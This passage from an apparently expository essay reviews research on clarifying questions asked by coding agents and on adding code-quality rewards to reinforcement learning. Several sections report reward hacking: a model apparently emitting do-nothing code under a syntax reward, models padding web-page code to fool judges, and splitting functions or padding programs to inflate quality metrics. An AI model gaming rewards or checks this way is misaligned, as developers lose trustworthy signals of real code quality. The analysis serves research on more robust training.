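The researchers removed information from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 played the user, with access to the full report. An AI judge provided the reward, because rewarding passed tests would have required complete runs of the coding agent at every training step. The judge scored each set of questions on four points: whether the edited report already contained the answers, whether the questions were specific to the issue, whether the user could answer them, and whether the questions sought the kinds of information most closely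 linked to success. Error messages ranked highest among those kinds of information, though the ranking is uncertain.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti led GPT-5 by three of the 250 issues in the test, so the two were about equally good. But Clariti asked 41% fewer questions.

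The formula gives a rough value for those questions. Clariti raised the success rate by 14.4 points. If a wrong attempt loses half the value that a right one gains, its three questions are together worth $0.144 \times 1.5 \approx 0.22$, or about 0.07 each. GPT-5's are worth about 0.04 each. A user who loses more than 7% of the program's value by answering one question would be better off letting the agent guess. These figures are averages, and a question about a missing error message may be worth far more than one about software versions.

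Vijayvargiya and colleagues also varied the reward. The success rate was 24.4% without the score for whether the user could answer and 32.0% without the score for useful information. Training only on example questions, without RL, gave 24.2%. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Their figures leave some doubt about this, because removing the answerability score lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano, whose questions were also answerable 34% of the time, helped the agent solve 29.6% of tasks.

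The share is low in every case. Even for Clariti, nearly two thirds of the questions asked for information that the full report didn't contain or that the agent had already been given. A real user might know more than the report contains, but might also lose patience with an assistant that asks such questions.

### Better questions, nearly the same code

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the clarifying questions without any training. A model lists many questions, then generates two plausible answers to each and writes three programs for each answer. The method runs all six programs on the same inputs and discards the question unless the programs for one answer consistently produce different outputs from the programs for the other.

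In the duplicate-customer example, three programs would compare names and three would compare email addresses. They would produce different results on a list with two people called Maria Silva, so the method keeps the question. It discards questions about choices that affect only how easy the code is to read or extend, such as what to call a variable inside the function, because the outputs would be the same.

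The study used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones from a benchmark that lists the questions an agent should ask. The benchmark supplied the answers, so no real users took part. Averaged over four models, the F1 score for finding the right questions was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best existing method.

The resulting programs hardly improved. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the necessary questions and passed 62.5% of the incomplete tasks. With *CONTRA* it asked 37% of them and passed 64.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

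One explanation is that these models guess well, so an answer often confirms what they would have done anyway. The tests may also fail to check the disputed behaviour, or the model may receive the right answer and still write a faulty program. Fang and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. Their results show that how many of the right questions a model finds is a poor measure of how good its code is. The researchers leave the effect on code quality over longer projects to future work.

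Instead of asking, an agent can guess and then tell the user what it guessed. In a demonstration, Claude Code had to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The feature needs version 1.25 or later of another library, but Requests still allowed version 1.21.1. With an older version, Requests would silently use other formats even though it was documented as supporting Brotli. Claude Code didn't mention this in its closing message, but a plugin based on *CONTRA* reported it, so the developer could raise the minimum version, add a warning or accept the mismatch.

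In 40 tasks from six Python projects, only 3% of the decisions that Claude Code reported came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have done. With the plugin, 46% did. A language model extracted and judged these reports. In the formula, such a report leaves $p$ unchanged but lowers $L$, because the user can correct a wrong guess before anyone builds on it.

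### What another message costs the user

Asking a question takes waiting time, attention and money, though everything so far has treated these as a single number. The wait depends on when the agent asks. If an agent stops to ask a question after two minutes and the user has gone to lunch, an hour may pass before it continues. A wrong guess on a twenty-minute job would have wasted less time. Asking everything at the start avoids this delay, but agents in *HiL-Bench* missed most gaps until they had begun to explore.

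The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of how much attention it demands from the user. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people recreate images with either the trained or the untrained assistant, and participants could stop answering whenever they liked. Those with the trained assistant answered fewer questions per image (2.81 versus 4.90), finished sooner (440 seconds versus 534), and produced images closer to the originals. But their questions and answers were longer, so their conversations averaged 267 words, compared with 195 for the untrained assistant.

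Wu and colleagues also found that, among 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, those who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Neither study involved code, where answering a clarifying question may mean opening a file or asking a colleague.

Checking for gaps also costs money. In the Brotli demonstration, writing the code took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The review took another 90 seconds, so the user waited more than three times as long for the report. Together, the review and a test that ran in the background raised the total cost by about half, to $0.70. This was a single run, but it shows that an assistant can spend a noticeable amount just deciding what to mention.

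What a user pays to answer a clarifying question depends on whether the plan charges per request or per token. In 2025, for example, GitHub began to count requests to Copilot's more powerful models against a monthly allowance and to charge for extra ones. Suppose one plan charges 4 cents per message and another charges $1 per million tokens that the model reads. Answering a question early in a session, at 2,000 tokens, costs 4 cents under the first plan and 0.2 cents under the second. Later, at 100,000 tokens, it still costs 4 cents under the first plan but 10 cents under the second, if the model has to reread everything at full price.

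A charge per message gives users a reason to put everything into one long request, and to accept a working but tangled program rather than use up another message asking the assistant to tidy it. A charge per token removes the incentive to combine requests early on, but makes a late clean-up expensive.

Combining requests could make the code better or worse, since the *SWE-IF* experiments showed a trade-off between following rules and solving tasks. Those experiments varied the order of the messages but not their price. None of the studies of clarifying questions described here charged users for messages or limited how many they could buy, so the effect of billing on code is still a hypothesis. A company that sells a coding assistant could test it by randomly assigning new customers to one of the two plans. It could then compare the length of their first requests, the number of follow-ups,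 and how much work it takes to add a feature to the code a few months later.

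## Training with code quality in the reward

Developers who want a model to write maintainable code could add a quality score to the reward for passing tests. The score could come from automatic checkers run on every program the model writes in training, or from a language model that grades each program's structure. Cursor already rewards coding style in Composer's training but hasn't published the effect on the code. The published experiments suggest that a quality reward usually raises the quality score, but it is much less clear that the code becomes easier to change.

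### Half of the reward for quality

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined existing checkers with several of their own. The resulting program looks for four kinds of fault:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Maintainability | Overly complex functions, unused code, too many parameters, missing documentation |
| Security | Outdated hash algorithms, passwords written into the code |
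| Performance | Files read inside a loop, text joined piece by piece |
| Reliability | Code that catches every error, loops that never end |

Each fault has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, the quality reward is $1/(1+W)$, and the total reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,\frac{1}{1+W}$$

The model gets the format reward for putting its answer in a single code block, and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests passed. GRPO compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same problem, so two programs that pass every test can now get different advantages.

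These weights have some odd consequences. The table assumes that every answer has the right format:

| Program | $W$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, no faults | 0 | 1.00 |
| Passes half of the tests, no faults | 0 | 0.85 |
| Passes all tests, one low-severity fault | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fails all tests, no faults | 0 | 0.70 |
| Passes all tests, one medium fault | 2.5 | 0.64 |

Under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, a tidy program that doesn't work at all gets a higher reward than a correct one with a single medium fault. Masud and colleagues advise developers to use preference rewards only for secondary goals and, where possible, to give them only when the code runs correctly. If Robeyns and Aitchison had treated their quality score that way, the tidy program would have received 0.20.

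They trained three small models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came with flawed code to improve. For each model they compared a run with the quality reward to a control run without it, using problems held back from training:

| Model | Quality score, control | Quality score, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
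| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The quality score rose for all three models. Because only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the reward caused the rise. OLMo, the smallest model, passed far fewer tests, although the paper concludes that correctness didn't suffer. By the formula, OLMo's gain in quality raised its reward by 0.037 and its loss in correctness lowered it by 0.026, so its reward rose overall.

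### The blind comparison

The model might only have learned to satisfy the checkers, so Robeyns and Aitchison tested whether its higher score reflected better code. They showed expert annotators pairs of programs from the two Qwen runs, in random order and without saying which run had produced which program. The annotators judged the program from the run with the quality reward to be of higher quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

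The annotators' clear preference may not be due to tidiness alone. This Qwen model also passed more tests than its control, so they may sometimes have preferred a program because it worked. In one published pair, both programs choose a sorting method by counting how many pairs of numbers in a list are out of order. The control's program sorts the list before counting, so it always finds none. The other program counts correctly, but it contains the same loop twice and calculates an unused MD5 hash of the list.

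In another pair, the program from the quality run multiplies the numbers in a list. It defines its upper limit once, as `MAX_PRODUCT`, as a maintainer would want. But it returns 1 whenever the input isn't a list, so a tuple (another kind of Python sequence) containing 3 and 4 gives 1 instead of 12, which the control's program returns. Because the function raises no error, the wrong result can go unnoticed and cause trouble later.

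The annotators judged short programs by reading them and did not have to extend any. The experiment therefore shows that a quality reward can lead at least one small model to write code that people like better.

### Five rewards on four models

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* approaches the subject from the other side and asks how different rewards affect correctness. It trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard Python problems, with one of five rewards at a time:

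- Execution: the share of tests passed.
- Static checking: the score from Pylint, an automatic checker, divided by 10.
- Syntax: 1 if Python can parse the code, otherwise 0.
- Format: 1 if the answer contains code that the training program can extract, otherwise 0.
- Similarity: how closely the wording and structure match a reference solution.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right like most language models. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. These are their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

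| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Execution | 0.915 | 0.848 | 0.591 | 0.683 |
| Static checking | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| Syntax | 0.896 | 0.841 | 0.494 | 0.665 |
| Format | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| Similarity | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.689 | 0.640 |

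Each problem accounts for about 0.006 of the score, so many of these differences amount to only a few problems. DiffuCoder had a much larger drop under the syntax reward, which rewards only valid Python. Its score fell from 0.652 to 0.494, meaning it solved about 26 fewer problems. The score also fell, though less, when the researchers trained it on easy or medium problems (to 0.591 and 0.573), so the drop wasn't just the result of one unlucky run.

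A syntax reward gives `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, the same score as a full solution. The researchers suspect that DiffuCoder exploited this and that diffusion models are more vulnerable because their answers have a fixed length, but they didn't test this explanation. They also limited the diffusion models to 256 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for the other models, which makes it hard to attribute the problem to the type of model.

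The static-checking result is more encouraging. Rewarding the Pylint score raised HumanEval results for three of the four models, even though Pylint checks for unused variables, needless complexity and other faults without running the code. For the two left-to-right models, static checking also added little training time, while the execution reward roughly doubled it. However, the study didn't measure maintainability, so we can't tell whether the higher Pylint scores led to code that was easier to change.

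### Small functions and padded programs

A model can raise many quality scores without improving the code, for example by writing needlessly small functions. Jackson and colleagues mention such functions but give no figures.

Suppose a function has 12 decision points and therefore a cyclomatic complexity of 13. If the model splits it into four functions with three decisions each, every function has a complexity of 4. This can improve the code if each function does one recognisable part of the work. But if the model calls them `part1` to `part4` and passes eight variables from one to the next, a reader has to look in four places to follow what used to be in one. A reward based on the average or highest complexity would be the same for both versions.

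Using the total instead creates the opposite problem, because it rewards the model for merging functions. Each function adds 1 to the total, so splitting this one raises it from 13 to 16.

Program length causes a similar problem. Robeyns and Aitchison add up all the faults in a program, so long programs tend to score worse even if they are just as tidy. Pylint's standard score divides the number of issues by the number of statements. A single style issue therefore lowers the score by a full point out of ten in a program with ten statements, but by only half a point if the model pads the program to twenty.

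In a review of 628 studies, Kadam found that using a single automated quality signal often leads to this kind of gaming. Some fixes passed the checker but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some models trained with RL wrote trivial code. Kadam also compared techniques for improving quality with best-of-n, a simple method in which the model writes several programs and a ranking program keeps the one with the best score. Training for quality clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of problems flagged by the technique's own checkers. In a separate comparison of 66 techniques on one model, 51 improved their main target relative to a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, and that result could be due to chance.

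This result is a serious argument against training with a quality reward, but best-of-n has to generate several programs for every request, while a trained model writes only one. The trained models in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment also wrote shorter code on average than the controls.

### Judges that read web pages and a judge that uses them

Qwen saw models exploit a judge when it trained them to build web pages. In *The Verification Horizon*, a language model judged each page from screenshots and source code, using a checklist of about 26 items on average that covered several areas, including function, content and layout.

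On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But in 15,698 comparisons between individual answers, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. The second result matters more for RL because the judge has to pick the better of two similar pages by the same model, and it could rank models well without being able to do this.

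When Qwen used judges of this type as the reward, models wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. The extra code raised their scores. A judge that reads the code for a drop-down menu may well count the menu as present even if clicking on it does nothing.

Qwen then built a judge that operates the page. A language model plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and another model scores the recording against the checklist. Letting an agent explore each page freely would have required too many resources and let early mistakes affect later steps.

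With this judge as the reward, the code stayed about the same length and the models got higher test scores. Qwen's explanation that the reward now depends on what the page does and not on its source code slightly overstates the difference, because the judge still reads the source code along with the recording. But the comparison does show that changing the judge can stop a model from padding its code.

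It doesn't show that the pages became easier to maintain. A page that repeats the same colour value in forty places looks and works the same as one that defines it once, so a judge that clicks through the pages is unlikely to score them differently.

### Written criteria

A developer who cares about the repeated colour can add it to a list of criteria, called a rubric, for a language model to check. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) describes a commercial model that the company trained to write "clean, maintainable code, not just code that passes tests". Senior engineers and maintainers of open-source projects helped with the training. According to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*, the training combined ordinary tests with rubrics and grading by agents.

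Cognition says the model writes less verbose code with fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. Avoiding unnecessary ones is a sensible goal because they can hide failures.

Cognition's announcement does not show whether the rubrics improved code quality. It reports a nearly leading score on SWE-bench Pro, very high speed, and daily use by many of the company's own engineers. But SWE-bench Pro grades code by tests, and engineers may like a fast model for its speed. A better test would train the model with and without the rubrics, then compare the two versions on a benchmark such as FrontierCode, which Cognition released the following year. Lu and colleagues tried to fool FrontierCode's rubrics before using them, and report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro.

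Rubrics can catch problems that tests miss. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores a project and writes a rubric for the task, and a model then grades proposed changes without running them. The rubrics flagged unnecessary edits and forgotten special cases even in changes that passed the tests. Scale Labs, which summarises the work, puts the rubrics' agreement with tests at 0.886, meaning that about 89% of the time, a randomly chosen change that passes the tests scores higher than a randomly chosen one that fails. The researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 attempts, not to train the model, which would have given it much more opportunity to exploit flaws in the rubrics.

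Many rubrics don't cover maintainability. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting an agent's reward before the agent finishes, instructs a rubric-writing model not to add separate criteria for avoiding duplicate code, extracting helper functions or cleaning up, unless the change itself shows a concrete risk to the task. This is reasonable because vague style criteria are easy to satisfy superficially. But the model might not count the tax rate copied into twenty files as a risk until the rate changes.

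### Slow programs that pass weak tests

Some kinds of quality don't need a separate score because better tests can cover them. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of speed, using the term "slow positives" for programs that give the right answer but take far too long on large inputs.

Suppose two programs check a list for duplicates. One compares every item with every other item, and the other keeps a record of the items it has already checked. With 1,000 items, the slow program makes about half a million comparisons and finishes almost at once. With a million items, it makes about 500 billion and could run for hours. If the tests use only short lists, both programs get the full reward.

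In the training data that Ye and colleagues examined, almost 40% of the problems had five tests or fewer. Their system uses a language model to write a program that generates inputs, including extreme ones, within the limits given in a problem's description. A correct reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system then writes deliberately flawed solutions and keeps the tests that expose them. It also keeps the longest inputs, which are most likely to make a slow program time out.

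The new tests caught as many as 95.6% of the flawed solutions, while the original tests caught 89.3%. A reduced set of about 20 tests per problem did almost as well. One version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 15.9% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark before RL, 18.7% after RL with the original tests and 20.1% after RL with the new ones.

Weak tests also make training less effective. On another set of problems, nearly every attempt soon earned the full reward, which left almost no differences for GRPO to learn from. The model reached 16.4% with the original set and 19.4% after the researchers had filtered the problems and generated better tests.

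Ye and colleagues didn't measure how fast the trained models' programs ran, so the speed benefit is plausible but unproven. The approach also can't be extended to maintainability, because tests of a program's current behaviour don't measure it.

### Whether more checks help

One can read these results as an argument against quality rewards, because Goodhart's law applies to quality scores as much as to tests. The scores may also not measure the right thing, since the static metrics that Patel and colleagues tested didn't help predict success on the next task.

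Developers can combine checks with different weaknesses and replace those that stop working. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the checks have to change with it. Qwen's shortcut monitor, which the team kept updating during training, is the best evidence for this. Jackson and colleagues likewise treat each exploit as a sign of a bug in their reward.

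Combining checks helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose a padded program fools each of two judges half the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both only a quarter of the time, but if they make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. Qwen compared two of its own models as judges of web pages, and they ranked the eight page-building models almost identically. Qwen rightly presents this agreement as a sign of reliability, but it probably also means that each judge would miss much of what the other misses.

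Simply adding rewards together can also do harm. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.909 on HumanEval with all five rewards combined, slightly below its score with the execution reward alone. DiffuCoder scored only 0.476 with format and execution combined, worse than with either one alone. With four rewards combined, it scored 0.573. When the researchers introduced the same four one at a time, moving on only once the model was doing well on the current one, it scored up to 0.646, still just below its score before the training.

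Renewing the checks seems better to me than accumulating them, but somebody has to notice when a check has stopped working. Developers can easily see that web pages keep getting longer, but they may not find out for months that code is getting harder to change unless they have somebody change it during training.

### A reward based on the next task

A developer could reward a program according to how well the next change goes. After the model's program passes its tests, the training system would hand it to a separate agent with a follow-up task, which the model being trained never sees. If $s$ is the share of follow-up attempts that succeed, the reward could be

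$$R = \text{pass} \times (1 + \beta s)$$

where $\text{pass}$ is 1 or 0 and $\beta$ sets how much the later work counts. In the tax example, the follow-up might be to change the rate from 20% to 25%. The follow-up agent has to stay the same throughout, because otherwise the reward could rise just because that agent had improved.

Wu and colleagues used a similar forward-looking reward for simulated conversations. Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain already contain sequences of tasks that could serve as follow-ups. None of the training experiments described here used such a reward for code, probably in large part because of the cost.

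An automatic checker takes much less time than a follow-up request. Robeyns and Aitchison's checker takes less than a second per program. Tests take longer. When Together AI, a cloud computing company, trained a coding agent, it stopped tests after five minutes, although the official benchmark allows 30. A follow-up needs a new agent session and then its own tests.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task under GRPO, four of them pass, and each of those four gets four follow-up sessions, each the same length as the original attempt. Training then needs 24 sessions per task instead of eight. The sessions can run in parallel, but the model can't learn from the group until the slowest one finishes.

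The result would also be very noisy. With four follow-ups, $s$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, while the average gap between human and agent code in Patel and colleagues' study was about 5.5 percentage points. If about half of the follow-ups succeed and each program gets $m$ of them, the standard error of the difference between two programs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{m}}$$

Each program would need 800 follow-ups for a 5-point difference to be twice as large as this error. Training doesn't need that much certainty about any one pair, since luck tends to cancel out over many tasks. But such a small difference would have a consistent effect only over a lot of tasks.

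The developer could run fewer sessions by using follow-up tasks only to check the other rewards. Running follow-ups for one task in a hundred would increase the number of sessions in this example by 2% instead of 200%. The results could show whether programs with better Pylint or rubric scores were still easier to extend. If they weren't, the developer would need to change the score.

Models could game this reward too. If the follow-ups were predictable, a model might build features in advance that nobody had asked for, such as support for six languages in a search tool that needs only Python. It might also learn to write code that suits the follow-up agent but not a person. To protect human maintainers, the developer would have to give some of the follow-up tasks to programmers and compare how long they take.
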